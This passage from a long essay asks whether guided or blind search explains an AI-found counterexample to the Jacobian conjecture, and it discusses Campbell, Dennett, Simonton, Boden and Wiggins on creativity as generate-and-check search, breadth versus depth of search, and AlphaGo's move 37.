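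The broader claim depends on what counts as brute force. Odrzywołek considers the objection that people use algorithms instead of trying every number, and replies that one can enumerate candidate algorithms too. Levin search does this, but with an enormous slowdown. If the claim is only that every discovery involves proposing ideas and testing them, it may be true, but it removes the distinction between trying everything and choosing what to try. It would then give no reason to think a blind search for Alpöge's map was feasible.

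### Finding the map by hand

Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, provides better evidence about the size of the search. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to show how someone could have found the map without AI. He made what he considered the simplest choice at each stage:

1. He fixed the third output as x + x²y + x³z. This equals x(1 + xy + x²z), and no output of an invertible polynomial map can be split into factors in this way. Any map that includes it and has a constant, non-zero determinant is therefore a counterexample, and there is no need to look for merging points.
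2. He assumed that z appears only to the first power in the other two outputs, so they have the form a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d depend only on x and y. The determinant then has the form Az² + Bz + C. To make it constant, A and B must be zero and C must be a fixed number.
3. He found that A is zero if b = u³ and d = xu², for any polynomial u in x and y.
4. Using the condition that B is zero, he settled on u = 1 + λxy, a = y²(p₂u² + p₁u) and c = y(q₂u² + q₁u + q₀). This leaves six unknown numbers. The condition also gives the three q's in terms of the others, so only λ, p₁ and p₂ remain.
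5. For C to be constant, p₂ has to equal λ, and p₁ has to equal λ²/4 + λ/2. The last condition is 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3.

The resulting map has a determinant of −1/9 everywhere. Apart from a rescaling of the variables and outputs, it is Alpöge's map.

Each choice of form removes an enormous number of candidates. The table compares the search spaces, assuming a computer that tests a billion maps a second. The first four rows allow whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, a range just wide enough to include Alpöge's map. The last two allow zero and positive or negative fractions with numerators and denominators up to 9.

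| Maps considered | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| All maps of degree 7 or less | 10^503 | 10^487 years |
| Those with 16 terms, like Alpöge's | 3 × 10^49 | 10^33 years |
| Those with the symmetry described above | 2 × 10^36 | 7 × 10^19 years |
| Those with the symmetry and 16 terms | 6 × 10^28 | 2 trillion years |
| Van den Essen's form with six unknowns | 2 × 10^12 | Half an hour |
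| Van den Essen's form with three unknowns | 1.4 million | About a millisecond |

In a sense, Odrzywołek is right, because a blind search in the last two rows would certainly succeed, and computers could have done it decades ago. But someone first had to choose that form, and this choice reduced the number of candidates far more than faster hardware could. A 90,000-fold speedup is equivalent to removing about five zeros from the number of candidates, whereas moving from the first row to the fifth removes about 490.

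### The advantage of hindsight

Van den Essen already knew Alpöge's map when he made these choices. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out that the map's third output factors, which led directly to step 1. In Alpöge's map, z also appears only to the first power, and 1 + xy plays the same role as u. Van den Essen is open about all this, and says he at first thought it too much to hope that his starting polynomial could be part of a counterexample.

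The choices probably looked much less natural before July 2026. Van den Essen had written a standard book on the subject, and in four decades of work he had not found this map by making the simplest choices. Earlier theory also gave people a reason to look elsewhere. Mathematicians had proved that settling the conjecture for certain maps of degree 3, in every dimension, would settle it completely. Rewriting a map in that form lowers its degree but adds dimensions, so a short counterexample in three dimensions becomes a complicated one in many dimensions.

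Suppose, using invented numbers, a searcher has to make six choices and sees five plausible options for each. That gives 15,625 combinations, and each may require several pages of algebra before it leads anywhere. This would be too much for most people, but a language model working in many sessions could try a good share of them. So a search can depend on good judgement and still need many attempts.

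Knowing that an answer exists can also help. In *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), a user told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the Gaussian moments conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model found one in four variables without further help. Claude Fable 5 then saw this example and found another in three variables. Mathematicians had already proved that the Gaussian moments conjecture would imply the Jacobian conjecture, so the Jacobian counterexample in July meant that both were false. The search for a small counterexample could still have failed, but some counterexample had to exist, whereas Alpöge did not know in advance that the Jacobian conjecture had one.

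### Comparing blind and guided search

What we can infer about the map's origin depends on the ratio of the result's probability under guided search to its probability under blind search with the computing power available. The same reasoning applies to the passer-by who opened the bicycle lock.

For Euler's conjecture, the ratio is close to 1 because a blind search through 18 million candidates was certain to succeed, so guidance could not improve the odds. The equation therefore gives no evidence of how Lander and Parkin found it. We know they used a direct search because they described their method.

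Suppose a blind search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture tests 10^20 maps, which would take about 3,000 of the fast computers in the table a year. Suppose also that it considers only maps with 16 terms, and that a billion of the 3 × 10^49 candidates are counterexamples, since the same map can appear in many different coordinates. Its chance of finding one is then about 3 × 10^−21. Guided search was also far from certain to succeed, since capable mathematicians had failed for 87 years. But even if its chance was only one in a thousand, finding a counterexample favours guided search over blind search by about 3 × 10^17 to 1.

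The billion is a guess, and nobody knows how many counterexamples there are among such maps. Blind search would have a reasonable chance only if there were about 3 × 10^29 of them. It would still be implausible if the model had tried many other conjectures first. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten well-known conjectures that AI reportedly disproved in 2026, and points out that general claims are attractive targets for AI-assisted search because a single example can disprove them. The list doesn't show how many attempts failed, but even with a thousand failures for every success, the odds in favour of guidance would be about 10^14 to 1.

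Tao's conclusion is well supported when the alternative is a completely blind search, but this comparison gives much less evidence about what the guidance was. The model may have understood a geometric idea, such as the tangent-line idea, and built the map from it. It may have guessed a promising form and then had a program try the remaining possibilities. Or Alpöge may have suggested the form and left the algebra to the model. All three explanations make the result reasonably likely, so we can't tell from the map which is correct. Its neat factors don't help, because anyone can tidy up a formula after finding it.

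This limits what the result can contribute to the debate about intelligence. By Newell and Simon's definition, whatever found the map made some wise choices about what to try. The model is unlikely to have copied the map, since no counterexample was known. But the credit for those choices might belong to the model, to Alpöge or to both, and dividing it requires a record of what each did.

### What is known about the search

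Very little of that record is public. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Shortly afterwards, Monash Lens noted that the details of the prompts and the model's output had not been published. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Alpöge didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Mathew told her that one could check that the result was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In September, van den Essen wrote that when he first saw the map, the method was unclear to him beyond the use of AI. No transcript of the original session seems to have appeared since.

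In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, an amateur, SonOfLilit, tried to reconstruct a chain of thought that leads to the counterexample. SonOfLilit showed the finished map to one copy of Claude Fable and asked it to write hints that didn't give away the answer. A second copy, which hadn't seen the map, tried to follow them. If it succeeded too easily, the first copy removed details, and if it got stuck, the first copy added more. The final hints included working in three dimensions, looking for a map that sends three points to one, and combining two functions whose determinants cancel. This is good evidence that the model could complete the search with such help, but it doesn't show that the original session followed the same route or that the model could have come up with the hints without seeing the map.

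Other projects have disclosed more. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude obtained a new result connected with the Riemann hypothesis in two sessions, using 31 million output tokens. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The company also published Claude's account of how it got there. That account is useful, but a full log would be better evidence, because a model may make its process sound neater than it was.

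*Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) describes a search in which GPT and Claude models worked together. A coordinating agent assigned some models to look for a proof and others a counterexample, and people advised on which targets mattered mathematically. An attempt to prove a related result produced a condition that the models then used to find the counterexample. The search was clearly guided, because what the models learned from one line of work determined where they looked next, though nobody could have inferred this from the counterexample alone.

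### What a controlled test would need

Researchers could still learn a lot by running Claude Fable 5 again. Anthropic released the model before the announcement, so the original version can't have learned the answer in training. It would have to work without internet access, since the answer is now easy to find online. The researchers would run the same prompt in many separate sessions and record how many succeeded. If the prompt didn't suggest a form for the map, any success would be much stronger evidence that the model could find one by itself.

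They could then add SonOfLilit's hints one at a time. If one session in 64 succeeded without a hint and half succeeded with it, that hint would be worth 5 bits. This would show how much of the guidance a person could have supplied. Google DeepMind similarly measured the value of AlphaEvolve's parts by testing reduced versions of it.

The log would also have to include every program the model ran. Otherwise, a session in which the model wrote a script to test a billion maps would count as a single attempt. For comparison, the researchers could give the same computing budget to a blind search and to a standard algebra program that starts with the symmetric maps. If the algebra program also found a counterexample, that would support a weaker version of Odrzywołek's claim, namely that ordinary software could have solved the problem once someone had chosen a suitable family of maps.

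The two-dimensional case would rule out hindsight, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true in two dimensions. But mathematicians have already proved it for all two-dimensional maps of degree 100 or less, so a blind search would have to start at degree 101, where a map has 10,506 coefficients. And if the conjecture is true in two dimensions, even the most intelligent search for a counterexample will fail.

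## Blind trial in evolution and in human thought

If guidance led to the Jacobian counterexample, it must have come from somewhere. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all guidance ultimately comes from blind trials, either in a person's own life or in the evolution of the species. This casts doubt on step 2 of the three-step argument, because if human intelligence grew out of proposing blindly and checking, it is less obvious that a process that does only this can't be intelligent.

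### Campbell's argument

Campbell called his theory "blind variation and selective retention". Something produces variations, a consistent test selects among them, and something preserves the winners. By "blind" he didn't mean random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon is blind in his sense, because its direction at any moment doesn't depend on where the ships are. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

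1. Existing knowledge can guide a search, but only as far as that knowledge reaches.
2. Beyond that point, the searcher can't tell which candidates will succeed, so the choice among them is blind.
3. The existing knowledge came from earlier trials, which were blind when they took place.
4. So every gain in knowledge depends on blind trials, recent or ancient.

Old knowledge can produce new answers without any blind step, which poses a problem for Premise 1. To find the square root of 2, someone can take any positive guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of the right value. Each step corrects the error of the last. Campbell could reply that the answer was implicit in the rule, and so not beyond what the searcher knew. That protects the premise, but makes it unclear whether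 a mathematical proof goes beyond what the searcher knew. The proof follows from the axioms, yet someone who knows the axioms may have no idea which steps lead to it.

Premise 2 is plausible but doesn't specify how much of a search is blind. A thief who knows that a bicycle lock opens with a date has reduced a 13.3-bit problem to 8.5 bits, and chooses blindly among the remaining 366 codes. The premise applies equally to a thief who has only two codes left and chooses blindly between them, so it can't support the claim that blind trials account for most of a search.

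Premise 3 is the boldest. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which states the same view, grants that people rarely approach a practical problem at random, but traces their expectations to earlier successes and failures. It presents the general claim as a postulate, and some evidence counts against a literal reading. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) points to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food by hearing the bell before meals, not by trying out actions. This kind of learning is extremely widespread, and even a worm with 302 neurons can do it. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions seems to be rarer.

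The dogs learned about that particular bell from their own experience, although a defender of Campbell can reply that natural selection built the capacity to form such associations by blind trial. Godfrey-Smith also notes that some specialists doubt whether experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning, so the counterexample is open to dispute. Still, premise 3 explains where the ability to learn came from much better than it explains everything animals learn with it.

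### Dennett on explaining intelligence

Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an explanation of intelligence must do. The law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed early in the twentieth century, says that animals repeat actions that bring good results and abandon the others. Behaviourists tried to explain all learning this way and failed, but Dennett thought they had understood an important point, that an explanation of intelligence can't take intelligence for granted. Economists may assume that buyers know what they want, but psychologists have to explain how such buyers come to exist. A theory that explains thinking by putting a clever little person inside the brain still has to explain how that person thinks.

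In the essay's reprint in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes how AI programmers avoid this regress. They divide a task among imaginary agents, then divide each agent's job among stupider ones, until the stupidest only have to do something like pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so no unexplained intelligence remains.

This argument is convincing, but it shows only that the smallest parts aren't intelligent. Those parts might add and compare without proposing anything. Dennett argues separately that learning must involve generate-and-check search. When a system learns, it acquires a design it didn't have before, and the information that picks out the new design must come from somewhere. If a programmer installs it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system has only carried out the old design. In every other case,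 some of the information is arbitrary, and the result will beat chance only if the system can check arbitrary contributions after they are proposed and reject the bad ones.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an arbitrary contribution. Dennett includes whatever the environment happens to supply, so Pavlov's bell would qualify as a proposal. Classical conditioning is then no longer a counterexample, but almost any learning from experience becomes a form of generate-and-check. Even then there seem to be exceptions. For example, a device that averages ten temperature readings gets a better estimate from accidental inputs without rejecting any of them.

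Unlike Ashby, who gave the checker nearly all the credit, Dennett also credits the proposer. The poet Paul Valéry remarked that invention takes two, one who makes up combinations and one who chooses, and that genius lies mostly in the choosing. Dennett accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because some proposers so rarely offer a bad idea that their choosers are "virtual yes-men". He adds that nobody can tell by simple inspection whether a stroke of genius was invented at that moment or resulted from earlier searches. Einstein's insights, for example, might have owed most to his thinking at the time, his education or his genes.

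### Moving the search into the head

Dennett later arranged these searches in a sequence that he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994). Each floor adds a way of searching to those below it.

| Creature | What it proposes | What checks the proposal | Usual cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | A body and its instincts, through mutation and recombination | Survival and reproduction | Death, or fewer offspring |
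| Skinnerian | Actions, which it carries out | Reward or punishment | Time, and sometimes injury or death |
| Popperian | Actions, which it tests internally first | An inner stock of information about the world | A little thought |
| Gregorian | Actions and plans that draw on other people's ideas | The same inner stock, enlarged by words and other tools | A little thought, because others have made many of the mistakes already |

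Skinnerian creatures are named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. The next kind is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that testing ideas internally "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The last kind is named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who thought that a well-designed tool, such as a pair of scissors, makes its user more intelligent.

Suppose one wild plant in ten is safe to eat. A Skinnerian animal that picks at random has a 10% chance of a safe first meal. A Popperian animal whose inner checker rejects 90% of the poisonous plants and none of the safe ones has a chance of about 53%. Both animals may consider plants in random order, so the improvement comes entirely from the checker. As Dennett stresses, the checker must contain a lot of information about the outside world to do this. Evolution, the animal's own experience or other animals must have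 supplied that information, often through more harmful kinds of failure.

Behaviour from a lower floor can look as if it came from a higher one. A beaver's dam seems to require planning, but when the researcher Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water, his beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This unusual situation showed how little their response depended on what a dam is for. The dam alone couldn't have shown this, because a planner might have built an identical one.

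The tower is more useful as a classification of searches than as a history of the mind. Godfrey-Smith would add "Humean creatures", which learn by association, and considers whether they belong between the Darwinian and Skinnerian floors. Dennett (2019) admitted that he had "skimped" on how evolution could have produced Popperian creatures from Skinnerian ones, and Gregorian from Popperian. But step 2 requires only that such creatures exist. A person who comes up with nine plans and rejects them is running a generate-and-check search, and people still regard this as thinking.

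### Degrees of blindness

Campbell never defined blindness precisely. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blamed the long dispute over the theory partly on this omission. His remedy was to describe each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the initial probability that the person produces the idea. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), he defines

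creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

An idea's blindness is then 1 − v. In the first formula, this factor stands for surprise, which both he and the philosopher Margaret Boden require.

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the standard formula for a quadratic equation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
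| A useful accident that nobody expected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A fairly likely idea, half-expected to work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unusual idea backed by a hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 |

The fourth row improves on a simple division because it allows an idea to be partly blind and partly guided. But the main conclusion, that the most creative ideas must be blind, follows from the formula because Simonton made ignorance of an idea's usefulness one of its factors. If an engineer reasons her way to an unheard-of design and knows before building it that it will work, then v = 1 and her creativity is zero under the formula.

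Simonton acknowledges that the theory can look like a tautology, and he responds by making predictions. Creative people should produce many useless ideas and should sometimes return to one they had set aside, as Picasso did in his sketches for *Guernica*. If they usually got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity. These are real tests, but a well-informed search for something difficult also involves failed attempts and returns to earlier ideas. Passing the tests would show that creative people are often uncertain, which is a much weaker claim than that they propose ideas blindly.

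### Three criticisms

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in 1998 that creative ideas are sighted. He argued that experienced people do better than novices because they use what they know to pick promising directions. He later compared the theory to a "conventional religious faith". Simonton replies that expertise takes people to the edge of what they know, and the theory concerns what happens when they go further. This fairly answers the charge that the theory ignores expertise. But if expertise also helps people choose which way to go from the edge, as it seems to, most of Sternberg's objection still stands.

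Liane Gabora, another psychologist, argued in 2005 that creative thought doesn't work like Darwinian evolution. Natural selection chooses among separate, competing variants, whereas a person often develops one vague idea, and each thought changes how the next one looks. Simonton answers that Campbell's theory never depended on Darwin, whom the 1960 article didn't cite. Simonton had called the theory "Darwinian" himself and now regards that as a mistake. The philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar theory in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. The theory also allows variations to come one after another. These points deal with the label, but Gabora's description of thinking remains a problem, because if each thought changes the next, earlier results are guiding the search.

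The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner distinguished several meanings of "blind" in a 2010 paper. If it means that ideas are produced independently of what would solve the problem, human thought isn't blind, because the thinker's knowledge of the problem shapes the ideas. If it means only that the thinker can't be sure an idea will work, human thought is blind, but trivially so. Simonton replies that she treats blindness as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees. There are cases in between, but the claim that creative ideas are blind to some degree is still open to the charge of triviality. To answer that charge, Simonton would have to specify how blind they are, and his three numbers are difficult to measure in a real person.

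### Withholding information from AI systems

Language models make the question easier to study because researchers can control what information a model gets about a problem and run the model many times. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University team tested whether AI systems propose more creative research ideas when given less information about the task.

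The team used five models and 12 tasks from biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience. In the first stage, a model read a description of the task, searched the scientific literature, and returned an idea with a paper to support it. In the second, a model read the complete task and wrote a program to carry out the idea. The researchers varied only the description given in the first stage, using summaries of different lengths. They collected 112 proposals for each model, task and level of information. The table compares limited with full information under the same instructions. The ranges show one standard error on either side.

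| Measure | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity (average of the top 1% of proposals) | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.462 ± 0.045 |
| Utility (average of the top 1%) | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.524 ± 0.043 |
| Originality (average of all proposals) | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.926 ± 0.004 |
| Non-obviousness (average of all proposals) | 0.713 ± 0.012 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |

The creativity score is the product of the scores for utility, originality and non-obviousness, following Simonton's formula. For utility, the researchers ran each program and compared its improvement over a baseline with the largest improvement any proposal achieved on that task. For originality, a language model grouped proposals that expressed the same idea, and proposals in smaller groups scored higher. A language model also judged non-obviousness by estimating how strongly existing knowledge suggested that the idea would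 work. This differs slightly from Simonton's v, which measures what the proposer knew.

The gains in originality and non-obviousness are clear. The evidence that the best ideas were more creative or more useful is weaker, because the ranges overlap. The top 1% of 112 proposals is little more than one proposal, so a few exceptional results could change these averages considerably.

People with PhD-level training checked some of the judgments. They agreed with the language model on 84% of the pairs it had grouped together and 73% of those it had separated. In a second check, they rated 150 successful proposals from 1 to 5 for how non-obvious they were. The limited-information proposals averaged 3.64, compared with 2.97 for proposals from a method that asked models to reason by analogy. This supports the scoring, but the raters didn't compare proposals made with limited and full information,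 so their ratings don't directly test the effect of withholding information.

The proposers also weren't blind in the sense that step 2 requires. They had learned from enormous amounts of text, could search the literature, and usually knew something about the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that too much detail anchors a model to familiar methods. That is a plausible reason to give a well-informed proposer less detail at first, but it doesn't show that a proposer would do better with no knowledge.

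The second half of the experiment fits Campbell's third premise rather well. The researchers used the results of 40,733 earlier proposals to train a model to predict which new proposals on the same tasks deserved testing. When the model ranked 5,783 new proposals, discarding the bottom half kept 82% of the most useful 5%, whereas discarding half at random would keep about 50%. The results of earlier trials could therefore guide later ones. However, the model learned from more than 40,000 tests and saved fewer than 3,000 on this batch, so its full value depends on how many more proposals it can screen.

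### Whether evolution is intelligent

Evolution has produced eyes, wings and human brains, so it would rank above any engineer if judged by its results. Its proposals are blind, because mutations don't occur in response to what an organism needs. But organisms that succeed pass on their genes, and the next mutations build on those genes. Natural selection is therefore a guided search, like the cumulative Weasel program, and step 2 doesn't settle whether it is intelligent.

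Yudkowsky regards evolution as a powerful optimiser that is extremely slow and has no foresight. In a 2007 essay, "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)", he used standard results from population genetics to show how slow it is. A new mutation that raises an organism's expected number of offspring by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. It usually disappears by chance while only a few organisms carry it. If it does spread through a population of 100,000, it takes about 768 generations on average. At 25 years per generation, one improvement takes about 19,000 years to spread, whereas a human engineer could copy an improvement from a colleague in an afternoon.

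Evolution's lack of foresight makes it hard to acquire two mutations that are useful together but harmful separately. If each occurs in one birth in 100 million, both will occur in the same birth only once in 10^16. Selection tends to remove either one before the other arrives, because selection acts only on a mutation's present effects, though chance sometimes preserves a harmful mutation for long enough, particularly in small populations. An engineer can accept a temporary loss because she has worked out what it will lead to. Evolution can't do this, although it has produced what Dennett calls Popperian creatures, which test actions in imagination before trying them.

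The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry made a more favourable case in their 2016 article "How Can Evolution Learn?", arguing that evolution and learning follow some of the same mathematical rules. One example is Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Suppose three types of moth make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population and leave offspring in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Multiplying each share by its relative number of offspring gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and dividing by the total of 1.9 gives new shares of 26%, 32% and 42%. Bayes' rule gives the same three figures when three hypotheses start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the probabilities they assign to the evidence are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4.

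By itself this similarity is weak evidence of anything like intelligence. Three savings accounts that grow at different rates change their shares of the total by the same rule, but they aren't learning. Watson and Szathmáry make a stronger argument based on how genes regulate one another. If selection repeatedly favours animals whose left and right legs match, it can also favour connections between genes that make both legs change together. A later mutation may then lengthen both legs at once. The mutation is still random, but its likely effects on the body now reflect what worked in the past.

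They compare this to a simple rule for training neural networks, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Trained networks can generalise, meaning they respond well to new cases that resemble old ones. In computer simulations, evolving gene networks have done something similar, producing useful new combinations of features that selection had favoured before. This can happen without foresight if the future has enough in common with the past. The simulations suggest that evolution can work this way, but how much of it actually does is much less certain.

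Watson and Szathmáry give good reason to place evolution above zero on Newell and Simon's scale, since earlier results can make good candidates more likely. Evolution is also general, having solved problems as different as flight and digestion. But it has needed an enormous number of trials, and nothing in it represents a problem or considers a solution before trying it. It is therefore reasonable to call evolution intelligent if the word means able to find solutions more efficiently than blind search, but not if it means having thought or reason, as Block used it.

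### Made of blind trials, or nothing but blind trials

Suppose a thief who knows nothing about how people choose their codes opens ten bicycle locks by trying every combination in random order. This takes about 50,000 blind tries. He notices that five of the codes were dates, though fewer than one code in 25 would be a date by chance. At the eleventh lock he tries the 366 dates first, and there is roughly an even chance that one of them will open it. This search is no longer blind, although all the evidence guiding it came from blind trials.

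According to Step 2, a process that *only* proposes blindly and checks is not intelligent. This can be true even if Campbell and Dennett are entirely right that intelligence is made of blind trials. The thief also remembers how his trials turned out and uses that memory to change what he tries next. A monkey at a typewriter does neither, so after a billion failures it types exactly as it did at the start. Levin search keeps track of how far it has got, but it does not use its failures to judge which programs look more promising.

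The distinction is also a reason not to dismiss a system merely because it contains a generate-and-check search. A critic would need to show that the system's past results don't affect its later proposals. They clearly do in people and in the language models in the Stanford experiment. Odrzywołek makes the opposite mistake in claiming that new knowledge always comes from disguised brute force. Even if every discovery has blind trials somewhere in its history, the discoverer may not have been searching blindly.

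## Creativity and the breadth and depth of search

A guided search can be very efficient and still find only what everyone expected. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose work shaped the study of creativity in computers, held that a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. It can be new to the person who has it or new in history. A child who notices by herself that adding up the odd numbers in order gives squares (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has been creative in the first sense, although Greek mathematicians knew this more than 2,000 years ago.

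Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- **Combinational** creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new ideas within a "conceptual space", which is an established way of thinking that some group of people shares and values. Someone who writes a new fugue by the usual rules is exploring.
- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules of the space, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before. Composers did this when they stopped writing in a key.

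*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) describes Boden's definition as output-focused, which is convenient for systems whose inner workings are hard to follow. But this focus also leaves the definition open to step 1 of the three-step argument, because with enough tries and a reliable judge, blind typing will eventually produce something new, surprising and valuable.

### Searching for ideas and searching for rules

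In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) restated Boden's account as a theory of search. He starts with a universe of all possible concepts, finished and unfinished, and adds three sets of rules. The examples in the table are for a composer of eight-note melodies within one octave of a piano.

| Rules | What they settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
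| R | Which concepts belong to the conceptual space | White keys only |
| T | How the creator gets from one concept to the next | Change one note at a time |
| E | How valuable a concept is | Whether listeners want to hear it again |

The twelve keys allow 12^8 (about 430 million) melodies, of which R admits 7^8 (about 5.8 million). T describes the proposer and E the checker. Two composers can work in the same style (the same R) and still produce different music because their methods differ.

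Exploratory creativity searches the space while the rules, R, stay fixed. But people can write the rules down, and a system can search through written rules just as it searches through melodies. Wiggins therefore treats transformational creativity as exploration at the level of the rules. In the example, there are only 2^12, or 4,096, possible sets of permitted keys, but checking them is hard. To judge a set, the composer has to write melodies with it and judge those. If each set takes 1,000 melodies to judge, judging them all takes about 4 million, and the composer's taste may have to change along the way.

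Whether a change counts as transformational depends on where someone draws the boundary of the conceptual space. A melody with one black key breaks the rules of a composer who uses only white keys, but it is ordinary exploration for a composer who already uses all twelve keys. Wiggins points out that if the space were the whole universe, exploration could reach everything and there would be nothing to transform. The monkey at the typewriter is in this position, since its search space already contains every possible text. New rules matter to searchers who can't try everything, because they change which candidates those searchers try early.

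Transformational creativity is not always the greater achievement. Wiggins observes that an idea within the existing rules can be so hard to reach that finding it is more significant than many changes to the rules.

### Breadth and depth on a fixed budget

How much of a space a system can explore depends on how it spends its tries. If it considers b options at each of d steps, it has to examine b^d lines. A budget of about a million final positions could pay for any of these searches:

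| Options per step | Steps | What the search can find | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | An unusual step whose value shows almost at once | Anything that pays off later than the second step |
| 10 | 6 | A plan of medium length made of fairly natural steps | Any plan that is longer, or that needs a step outside the first ten |
| 2 | 20 | The distant consequences of the most obvious steps | Any plan that needs someone's third choice |

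The narrow searches depend heavily on the proposer that picks the options. Suppose there are 1,000 possible steps at each point and only one is right. If the proposer keeps ten at random, the chance that the right step is kept six times in a row is one in 10^12. If a well-informed proposer includes the right step in its ten 90% of the time, the chance is 53%. The broad search depends less on its proposer but more on its checker, which has to recognise a promising position long before the outcome is clear.

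A searcher can try more options at some steps than at others. Trying 1,000 options at the first step and two at each of the next ten gives 1,024,000 lines, each eleven steps deep. This suits problems that need one strange idea followed by a long stretch of routine work.

The psychologist Bernard Nijstad and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people reach original ideas by two routes, flexibility and persistence, which resemble breadth and depth of search. If asked for ways to improve a school, a flexible person might produce two ideas in each of ten categories, and a persistent person ten ideas in each of two. Persistence can work because people usually think of the common ideas in a category first and reach the unusual ones only after using those up. The resemblance is loose, though, because ten ideas about school meals are alternatives and don't build on one another as ten steps of depth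 do.

Users of language models choose between breadth and depth when they decide whether to sample many short answers or one long chain of reasoning. If a proof needs more steps than a short answer has room for, no short answer will contain it, however many are sampled. But a long chain may commit to a bad approach at the start. If a model picks the right approach one time in five and never reconsiders, one chain succeeds 20% of the time, while at least one of ten independent answers succeeds 89% of the time.

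Experiments fit this mixed picture. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that using all the available computation to revise one answer worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder ones. In 2025 Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues showed that for some problems, such as tracing whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain can do as well as exponentially many short ones. But Michael Hassid and colleagues reported the same year that when a model answered one question several times, its shortest chain was correct more often than its longest, perhaps because a model keeps writing when its reasoning has gone wrong. These studies used older models. Newer models often try several approaches within one long chain, so the length of an answer is a poor guide to the depth of the search.

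### AlphaGo's move 37

The board game Go punishes a badly spent budget severely. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and a typical position offers about 250 moves. A million positions would not be enough to examine every sequence of three moves. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, explains how its three main parts divided the work:

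1. The *policy network* limited the breadth. It learned from 28.4 million positions in games between strong players until it could predict an expert's move 56% of the time, and then practised by playing millions of games against earlier versions of itself. It gave each possible move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few.
2. The *value network* limited the depth. It estimated from a position alone who was likely to win, so the search didn't have to continue to the end of the game. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because several positions from one game had led it to memorise results.
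3. The *tree search* simulated possible continuations. It combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games, called rollouts, and used them to decide which moves to examine further. AlphaGo then played the move it had examined most often.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalls that Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

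According to Google, DeepMind's parent company at the time, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, as saying that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It measures how unlikely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was. With 36 stones on the board, a player choosing at random among the 325 or so empty points would have been about 30 times as likely to play it as a human was by that estimate. Generating an unusual move was therefore easy. It was harder to find out that the move was good, and the rest of the system had to do this because the policy network had nearly ruled the move out.

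The tree search could do this because it gave neglected moves a bonus. In outline, each simulation followed the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

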